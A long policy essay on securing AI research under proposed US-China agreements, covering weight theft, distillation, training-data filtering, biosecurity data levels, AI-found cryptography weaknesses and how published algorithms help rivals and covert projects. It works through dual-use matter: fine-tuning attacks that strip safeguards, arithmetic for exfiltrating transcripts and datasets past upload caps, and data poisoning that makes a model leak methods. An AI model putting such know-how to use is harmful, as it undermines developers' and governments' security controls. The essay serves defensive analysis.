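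Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. But relying on secrecy is dangerous because it leaves flaws in place, makes designers feel safer than they are, and deprives them of help from outsiders who would have found their mistakes. They call the opposite approach security by transparency, and cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws quickly.

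Security researchers normally report a flaw in private and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it. The public database would need an exception for such reports. Otherwise, anyone who warned the operators about a hole in the datacentre's defences would also reveal it to attackers.

AI companies don't follow Kerckhoffs's principle completely. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on weights but redacts the caveats on six of them, according to rud.is. RAND's SL4 also includes treating some details of the security system as sensitive. Such secrecy is compatible with the principle as an extra layer, provided that the weights would be safe without it. Plan A would add another reason for openness, because the US and China would have to rely on monitoring devices in each other's datacentres, and neither is likely to trust a device whose design it can't inspect.

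The principle applies in part to the research itself, if the weights are treated as the key. Nobody can work out a model's weights by reading its training code, just as nobody can work out a key by reading the description of a cipher.

But replacing a leaked key stops it from opening anything new, while a stolen model keeps working for as long as the thief has a computer to run it on, even if the owner trains a better one. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. Noticing a theft afterwards therefore does much less to protect weights than to protect keys.

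An encryption key is also arbitrary, so someone who knows exactly how the encryption works still needs that particular key, and nobody has enough money to guess a 256-bit one. But someone who knows exactly how a company trained its model can train another with different weights and similar abilities, if they have enough chips and data. RAND quotes estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which most people can't afford but a state or a large company can.

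Kerckhoffs's principle is a good argument for publishing the design of a datacentre's defences. It doesn't show that publishing training methods is harmless, because others could use those methods even if the weights were perfectly secure.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Storing a model's weights securely does not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains another model on the answers of a stronger one. This transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without copying its weights. A cipher, by contrast, is designed so that an enemy can collect any number of encrypted messages without learning anything useful about the key.

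Securing weights also doesn't prevent people from using a model without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies gained access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, for roughly two weeks in spring 2026. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route the same day it learned of the problem from an outside tip.

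According to rud.is, Anthropic treats distillation as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to produce a real improvement in coding, offensive hacking or biology. That many transcripts can be tiny compared with a weight file. At 50 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts take up 500 megabytes, which would pass through the one-megabyte-per-second connection in less than nine minutes.

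Companies defend against distillation mainly by making their models' outputs less useful for training. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has shown users summaries of its models' reasoning by default. For Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to shorten and rephrase much of the text Fable writes between the steps of a task. Fable also refuses requests related to distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on its launch. RAND's SL3 adds a limit on how many requests a user can make with the same login.

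Anthropic tested the rewriting by training other models on transcripts from its service. Those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking when the defences were on, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as other ways of copying a model become more difficult.

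Total research transparency would remove much of this protection for models at the R&D sites, because anyone could ask for their chains of thought. At 50 kilobytes each, 1.7 million transcripts could leave the sites every day, about 170 times the number in Anthropic's definition. The public database would offer them free to everyone, including people who had never been customers and whom no company had checked.

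Plan A's control of chips would limit what a copier could do with this material, since training on transcripts still takes hardware. But it takes far less than training a frontier model from scratch, and a copier could start from one of the strong open-weight models people have already downloaded. The operators could move the most useful reasoning into the opaque database or release only paraphrases of it. Safety researchers outside the site would then not see the original wording, which may be what they most need when they suspect a model of hiding something.

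## Training data and findings that stay restricted

An R&D datacentre might withhold raw reasoning as well as weights. Operators would also have reasons to withhold personal and customer data, text that belongs to someone else, data that teaches a model dangerous biology, some training settings, and discoveries that are dangerous in themselves. Under total research transparency, some of this would go into the database that no human can view. Some of these reasons are much better than others, and a company could use any of them as an excuse to hide something embarrassing.

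### Personal data, copyrighted text and training settings

Training text contains names, addresses and medical details that people posted online. Some developers also train on their customers' conversations. Publishing this material would expose the people in it and would often be illegal. For example, EBRC (2026), a research consortium for engineering biology, notes that US laws on health privacy and genetic information cover human genomic records.

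Restricting access to the collection doesn't fully protect its contents, because language models sometimes memorise rare passages and repeat them. An outsider who bought computing time in the R&D datacentre could try to extract such passages from a checkpoint, so operators would have to check experiment results for private data as well as for pieces of the weights.

Copyright can also prevent a company from publishing its training data. A company that pays a newspaper for permission to train on its archive doesn't usually get the right to share it publicly. Ai2 publishes Olmo 3's training text, but much of that text comes from public web pages. When companies keep training data secret, writers and publishers can't easily find out whether their work was used without permission.

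The European Union's AI Act takes a middle course. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose AI model in the EU have had to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. For older models, they have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, a company must:

- name the large public datasets it used
- name its web crawlers, and list the top 10% of the websites they copied from, ranked by the amount of content taken
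- state whether it licensed private data, trained on its users' data or used material that other AI models generated
- describe how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content

The company doesn't have to publish the data or list individual works, and it gives the total size only in broad bands. One band for text runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 9.3 trillion would fall in the same band as a collection several thousand times smaller. A large newspaper could probably find its site on the list of websites, but most bloggers couldn't find theirs.

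Safety researchers would learn less from the summary than copyright holders would. They couldn't use it to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a published test. A company also wouldn't have to disclose whether it had removed text about viruses, because most such text is legal.

The case for withholding training settings is weaker than the case for withholding private data, because secrecy here mainly slows down people who want to copy the model. A rival with enough chips can still find good settings by experiment. Secrecy could also hide important choices, such as how strongly training rewards a model for pleasing users compared with telling them the truth. A researcher trying to explain why a model flatters people would want to know that setting.

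### What a published method can't reproduce without the data

Withholding a small part of the data can keep a particular ability from people who follow a published method. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested what happens when a model never sees text about dangerous biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the same architecture and 550 billion tokens of text, and varied mainly which documents they left out.

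The team had an existing language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A program then searched the training text for these terms. In the stricter version of the filter, the team removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage of training another model, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back, which roughly halved the number removed. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

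To measure the effect, the team used a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of four answers, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The team also made a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

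The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred. One of those safeguards stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or perhaps a hundred dollars' worth of computing, but the creators of the attackers' data had spent over $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data could become the main obstacle for someone trying to restore a dangerous ability, although 10,000 steps is not very many and a determined attacker could run more.

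The experiment supports one part of the case for publishing methods while restricting data. Two models trained in nearly the same way had similar general abilities but very different knowledge of one subject. If a company trained a model on restricted virus data for approved laboratories, an outsider could copy its code exactly and still not get the knowledge that came from the data.

This protection has several limits. The filtered models could answer the questions when the team gave them a relevant scientific abstract, so a model with a search engine could make up for much of what it had never learned. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The models were also small and not trained as chatbots, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether someone could use a model to make a weapon.

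Filtering training data has had mixed results elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked badly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as abusive language, and one test found it ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. It isn't clear whether filtering could remove skill at attacking computer systems without also removing skill at defending them. Larger models might also infer missing facts from the harmless text that remains.

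Small datasets are also harder to guard than weights. The documents in the fine-tuning attack contain roughly 150 million tokens, or about 600 megabytes of text. A thief could copy them out of an R&D datacentre in ten minutes, even with the upload cap.

A published filter could help someone assemble the dangerous data. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had removed. But those documents came from public web text, and anyone with a working filter can run it on similar text and keep what it flags. An R&D datacentre that published its filtering code might therefore have to withhold the list of key terms and the classifier's weights.

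### Grading biological data by risk

Withholding data works only if people can't get the same data elsewhere. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of its authors restored part of this ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses. Such sequences are easy to find. According to EBRC, American rules on the most dangerous pathogens cover physical possession of them but not their genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases.

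This is why recent proposals concentrate on data that scientists haven't produced yet. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article by twelve researchers in *Science*, proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels". More than a hundred researchers had already endorsed controls on such data around a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. The *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data* paper, which shares several authors with the *Science* article, gives these examples:

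| Level | Examples of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | nearly all biological data | open |
| BDL-1 | genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect complex organisms | managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | which animals a virus can infect, how long it survives outside them, how it escapes detection | only users whose identity the provider has checked |
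| BDL-3 | what makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | altered viruses that spread better or do more harm than natural ones | advance screening of users, inside a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send programs to the data and receive only results that somebody has checked. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records. This is like an R&D datacentre under total research transparency, except that only approved people can use it. For the highest levels, scientists also couldn't take away the weights of a model they had trained on the data.

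Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses that need testing. They assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce. If future models can predict a virus's other properties the same way, the two upper levels will protect much less than intended.

The charity NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes controls on the models instead of the data. Its *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter checks on users of riskier tools. The two approaches could work together, because restricting a tool does little if anyone can train a similar one from open data.

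Both would slow down some legitimate scientists. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the five levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. That would have helped once everyone recognised the emergency, but scientists also need to share data quickly while they are still working out whether there is one.

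### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Restricting data can't help when an AI system discovers something dangerous by itself. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

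The companies did publish what people needed to protect themselves. The weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these methods by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of national security systems to hurry too. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare telling people to assume that the problem affected anything using two very common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Naming these methods gave potential attackers a hint about where to look, but otherwise few organisations would have known what to replace.

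Accounts of what the government asked for conflict. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request from the Trump administration, but couldn't establish whether every company had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. On December 8, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed the accounts of a pause.

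The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the evidence supports the claim that discoveries may not stay contained. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too. A pause would make more sense if rivals could find the weaknesses only by stealing the work, but then better security might be enough to stop them.

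Anthropic has published attacks that didn't threaten anything in use. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described one attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. It seems sensible to publish attacks unless working systems depend on the broken method, and outsiders can check afterwards whether a company followed this rule.

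Outsiders can't check much while the findings are secret. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. A company could even prove that it had such an attack without revealing it, by forging a signature on a message chosen by an outsider. The December findings probably don't allow this. According to VandeHei, the companies hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public therefore has to trust the companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses are. Outsiders had previously been guessing whether such weaknesses had been found at all. On November 28, Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) offered a reason to doubt that AI companies were keeping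 such breakthroughs secret.

Total research transparency, as the AI Futures Project describes it, has no suitable place for an attack that a model discovers. Anyone could make the attack public by requesting the model's reasoning from the transparent internal database, while the opaque database would shut out even the people who need to repair the affected systems. The datacentre would need another category of data, open only to a short list of named people.

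The agreement between the US and China makes it difficult to restrict access to some findings. American officials would hardly want Chinese inspectors to have details of a weakness in American encryption. But if either government could keep files from the other's inspectors, it could also hide a forbidden experiment. The two governments could perhaps let inspectors see how much computing power the secret work used and what kind of program ran, but not the result.

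### Who decides, and who checks

In the cryptography case, the companies and the government decided in private what to disclose and when. VandeHei says their conversations date back to the summer. He compares the NSA's little-known reviews of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, but approves of how it handled this episode. The outcome looks reasonable, since the public got a warning and a remedy without instructions for an attack. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that stays secret, and nobody outside the group could object.

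Bloomfield and colleagues want a more independent process for biological data. A board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics would write specific rules for private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, reviewers would have to answer by a deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The paper contrasts this with the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data and scientists have little chance of overturning a refusal.

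The AI Futures Project lists what belongs in the opaque database but doesn't describe a similar body to settle doubtful cases. If companies made the decisions, they would probably withhold too much, because they would take most of the blame for a dangerous release but suffer little from unnecessary secrecy. Laws that let companies redact their own safety documents give them the same incentive.

A public register of everything withheld would make this easier to notice. It could list each file's type and size, the reason for withholding it, who approved the decision and the next review date. This would be more useful than the EU's summary, because a reader could see that one company withheld ten times as many safety tests as its competitors and ask why. The register could also include a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that a later reviewer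 could confirm nobody had changed the file.

Review dates would suit the cryptography findings particularly well, because those findings become less dangerous as people replace the vulnerable systems. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so the findings won't become harmless immediately. Biological data may never be safe to release, because people can't update the human body the way they update software.

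Inspectors could also test directly whether data is dangerous by having the datacentre train two small models, one with the restricted data and one without it, much as O'Brien and colleagues did. If both models scored equally badly on dangerous biology, the company would have a weak case for secrecy, though a larger model might still learn more from the same data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for such experiments to decide which data belongs at which level. No such test exists for a claim that a file contains private conversations or a licensed archive, so somebody independent, or an AI system that both sides trust, would have to examine the file.

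## What rivals and covert projects gain from published algorithms

Even if weights and dangerous data stayed inside the R&D datacentres, total research transparency would give everyone else the methods, and both rival companies and covert projects would use them. How much this would help them depends on how far better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips.

### How fast algorithms improve

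Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model to a fixed test score. In their July 2026 study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that the amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company that needed 1,000 chips for a training run could therefore get the same result a year later with about 350. A developer's effective compute is its computing power multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

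Newer estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the fall in the price of running open-weight models and subtracts the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability improves with more computing power, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only models that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, one for running models and three for training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that also covers the later stages of training, which most studies miss.

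| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | training, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | running open-weight models | about 3× |
| Tadepalli | pooled estimates | about 2.5× (range 1.5–7.5×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | training | about 4–8× |
| Epoch AI | all stages of training | about 10× (range 2–50×) |
| MIRI | record-setting models only | about 60× |

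People inside the companies know more than outsiders but don't publish their data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI attributes the wide range of estimates mostly to missing information. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and models soon score too high on any one test for it to keep tracking progress.

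Some of this progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that most of it does, since companies have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and text written by other models. If so, a regime that publishes methods and withholds most of the data would give away less than one would estimate from the figures. But rivals could still read the code that filters and generates the data, and use it to make their own data.

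### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help a large developer far more than a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. The first replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The second was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text.

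Epoch AI describes experiments in which a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM in a training run of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, but the largest experiments used about 100,000 times fewer operations, so the figure is little more than an extrapolation.

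Google and its subsidiary DeepMind published both changes years ago, so every rival already has them. Future insights of this kind would help someone with only a few chips very little. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some well-known improvements made very small models worse, but others helped at every size, and the paper concludes that limits on hardware can't prevent all gains from algorithms.

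Scale also affects who can discover a method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a technique that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A team that could run only the small test might discard it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that small tests also hid the benefits of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory wasn't a serious problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Publication would therefore give a medium-sized project the results of large experiments that it couldn't run itself.

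*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Computing power explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Progress shared across the industry made training about 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while the computing power used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold.

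Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others. Among the major developers, the computing power needed for a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. So a rival with few chips probably couldn't take the lead by reading published research, but it could reproduce older abilities with much less computing power than they once required. This is a problem if one of those abilities is dangerous, because an attacker doesn't need the best model.

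Publishing code wouldn't remove all the differences between developers, because they also differ in their private data and in the help they get from stronger models. The dataset covers little of the recent work on training models to reason at length.

### GPT-2: a published method with withheld weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper describing how the model worked. At first, OpenAI released only a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training text and training code. It then released larger versions in stages.

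In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Brown University graduate students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, with colleagues, released their own model of the same size, described in *OpenGPT-2*. They adapted public code from a similar model and assembled their own collection of web pages, removing very short documents, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. The cloud computing for training cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the original weights that November.

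Gokaslan and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. Replicating it was difficult, but mostly in tedious ways. Connor Leahy, a student who made a separate attempt, complained bitterly about Google's documentation and error messages in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*.

Frontier models now cost thousands of times as much to train, so two students couldn't repeat this with one of them. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had spent about three hours and $73 training a model that beat GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests (Willison, 2026). He put the original cost at $43,000, so the cost had fallen about 2.5-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. At that rate, a training run that costs $200 million today would cost about $330,000 in seven years. Withholding the weights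 of a model with a published recipe delays rivals, and the length of the delay depends on who can get chips and how fast methods improve.

### What it takes to keep methods secret

A developer loses less by publishing a method if rivals would soon have obtained it anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how well a company could protect its methods. They consulted twenty experts in AI and security in a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews, and searched the literature for past thefts. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The team then compared these ratings with the experts' opinions of the defences, and adjusted any of its security levels that looked too weak or too strict.

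The study lists 44 ways of obtaining an insight. Most also appear in RAND's earlier study of model weights, but six are new:

- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- getting it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned about the company's methods

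The experts worried most about leaks through people. Stealing a model means copying a large file, but someone could have learned the idea behind the transformer from an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some attacks, such as exploiting exposed passwords, looked feasible even for amateurs.

RAND's five "insight security levels" face the same classes of attacker as its levels for weights, and add further measures to them. The upper levels would change researchers' lives considerably:

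| Level | Some of what it would require |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | monitoring software on important machines |
| ISL2 | sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | formal compartments with separate confidentiality agreements; no personal devices; software that watches for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | isolated networks; remote work only from approved places; strict rules on foreign travel; reporting of relationships; review of social media posts; screening on the way out |
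| ISL5 | government-style vetting; no remote work; housing on site; nobody working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

The last requirement would be especially awkward because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas. The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worth their cost, although most of them didn't dispute that strong security was needed and would be expensive.

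Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who don't recommend secrecy or openness in general, observe that stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But to benefit from the method, the thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

### Filtered transparency, algorithmic security and a halt

The AI Futures Project considers it "incredibly difficult" to protect methods at the highest level. Total research transparency relies instead on preventing companies from discovering many new insights.

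Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors. Finished weights could leave for the inference datacentres, and partly redacted reports could leave once both governments had approved them. The researchers could also go home, and the AI Futures Project expects most leaks to come through them, because people can remember a method.

Keeping algorithms secret would require researchers and auditors to stay on site and send no information out. Even a harmless-looking report might contain a hidden message, so only the weights sent to inference datacentres could leave the site. Everyone outside would have to trust the auditors' judgement about safety without seeing the evidence.

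Governments could also halt AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors would then check declared chips in person and wouldn't need to see anyone's code. In Plan A's story this happens for about six months in 2029.

The AI Futures Project gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak: 67% under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of large improvements to datasets, which wouldn't leak. The group gives no figure for a halt because it assumes that nobody would be discovering new methods that could leak. It stresses that its members aren't security experts, and would like forecasts from people who are, including forecasts of how quickly methods would leak.

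If methods improve threefold a year for five years, efficiency rises 243-fold. If the shares apply to the logarithm of this gain, as if progress consisted of many equal steps and a covert project learned 67% of them, the covert project's efficiency would rise by a factor of 243 to the power of 0.67, or about 40. Applying the shares this way is an assumption for illustration and not part of the group's estimates.

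| Arrangement | Share leaked | Covert project's gain at the full pace | Gain if regulation halves the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 40× | 6× |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13× | 4× |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2× | 1.5× |
| For comparison: someone with every method | 100% | 243× | 16× |

On these figures, full publication gives a covert project one more year of progress in every five than filtered transparency does, and over two and a half more than algorithmic security does. These results depend heavily on the assumption about how the shares apply. If the shares applied directly to the 243-fold gain, a covert project would get 163-fold under full publication, 114-fold under filtered transparency and 34-fold under algorithmic security, so even algorithmic security would appear to leak a lot. The table excludes anything the covert project discovers for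 itself.

In this example, a covert project gains less when research moves at half the pace and is fully published than when it moves at full pace under filtered transparency. This supports the AI Futures Project's priorities, provided that governments can slow algorithmic progress.

### How far a covert project would get

One of the plan's authors argues in *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects, so the plan lets companies keep adding chips while it holds back new algorithms. A reader there quotes the plan's estimate that if China started hiding chips a year before the agreement, it could keep 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US clear evidence of cheating.

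In one version of the story, a covert project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research and development. With a 40-fold gain, the covert project's chips could do the work of 20 million using the original methods. The lawful projects would have 200 times as many chips and the full 243-fold gain, so their effective compute would still be about 1,200 times the covert project's. Under filtered transparency, it would be about 3,700 times as large.

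A covert project would therefore be very unlikely to overtake the lawful ones, but published algorithms could help it reach a dangerous level of ability sooner. It would also be large enough to benefit from methods that work only at scale. In a hundred days, 500,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

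Better methods might also speed up the covert project's own research. If AI systems do the research, making them more efficient lets the project run more of them on the same chips. Tadepalli models this feedback with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. In the model, progress keeps accelerating by itself only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and becomes efficient enough to run in large numbers. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability.

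The pace of efficiency gains was the model's largest source of uncertainty. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations where the pace was in the fastest fifth, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth. A covert project that received efficient methods from outside would get some of these gains without doing the research itself. But the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and a project with a small hidden supply might run short of those first.

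Lawful rivals would gain more than covert projects because they have the hardware to use what they read. American companies would lose much of their lead over Chinese ones, though that lead may not be very long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the US paused alone. One critic of Plan A worries more about its agreement collapsing after years of publication, because dozens of companies might then be able to build superintelligence, where previously only one or two could.

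### Modest hardware and models already in circulation

All this assumes that advanced AI will keep needing many chips. The commenter who wanted governments to restrict AI research to people with security clearances thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a much more efficient learning algorithm, which could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that rules based on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

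How soon that could happen depends heavily on how fast methods improve. A good graphics card running for a year can perform perhaps 2.5 × 10²¹ useful operations, about 1/40,000 of the operations in a 10²⁶-operation training run. If methods improved threefold a year, they would close that gap in about ten years, which is how long Plan A is meant to delay superintelligence. The gap would close in under five years at tenfold a year, and in under three at MIRI's sixtyfold.

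Another reader on the same page replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to the finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Such gains wouldn't carry over to a single graphics card. This is good evidence about past improvements to language models, but not much evidence about a new kind of AI that works on different principles.

One AI Futures Project author answered that the plan makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. A sceptical reader doubted that officials could do this well. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model "smoother to use", and academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. By the time American regulators have discussed it with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the US have copied the technique. The reader expected such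 rules to slow progress by no more than half, and would rather control chips and chip factories, which are physical objects that inspectors can find.

Secrecy might not save the agreement either. If inspectors from both countries worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about a very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The first commenter accepted that this would still be very bad, but argued that the main benefit of secrecy is to delay the discovery, because most technologies have advanced through people freely sharing their ideas. This is a better argument for secrecy than the fear of leaks, and it applies to all publication, including the reports that filtered transparency would allow.

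Another reader objected that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models wouldn't cover the ones people have already downloaded. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods for improving a finished model, which are often cheap enough for a small team to use.

Chip controls would help with the largest models. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty H100s, and that many would be hard to buy unnoticed under Plan A. But the larger Olmo 3 model fits on one. Restricting data would help too, since a published technique for teaching a model about viruses achieves little without good training data. But training data for other abilities, such as breaking into computers, is much easier to find or generate.

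The datacentre could delay publishing a technique that makes small open models much more dangerous, as it might with the cryptography findings. But reviewers would have to recognise the danger before anyone requested the file, and total research transparency is supposed to release most methods immediately. Filtered transparency would give reviewers more time, which seems a real advantage even if nearly half of the methods eventually leaked.

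### Restricting the research itself

MIRI would go much further and stop the research. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Training Olmo 3's larger model took roughly 10²⁴ operations, right at the limit for a ban. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

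The coalition would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification of the agreement. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for an exception. If methods improve threefold a year, the limits on chips and training would have to become three times stricter every year to have the same effect. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone gave about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Finally, an entirely different approach to AI might need very little computing power.

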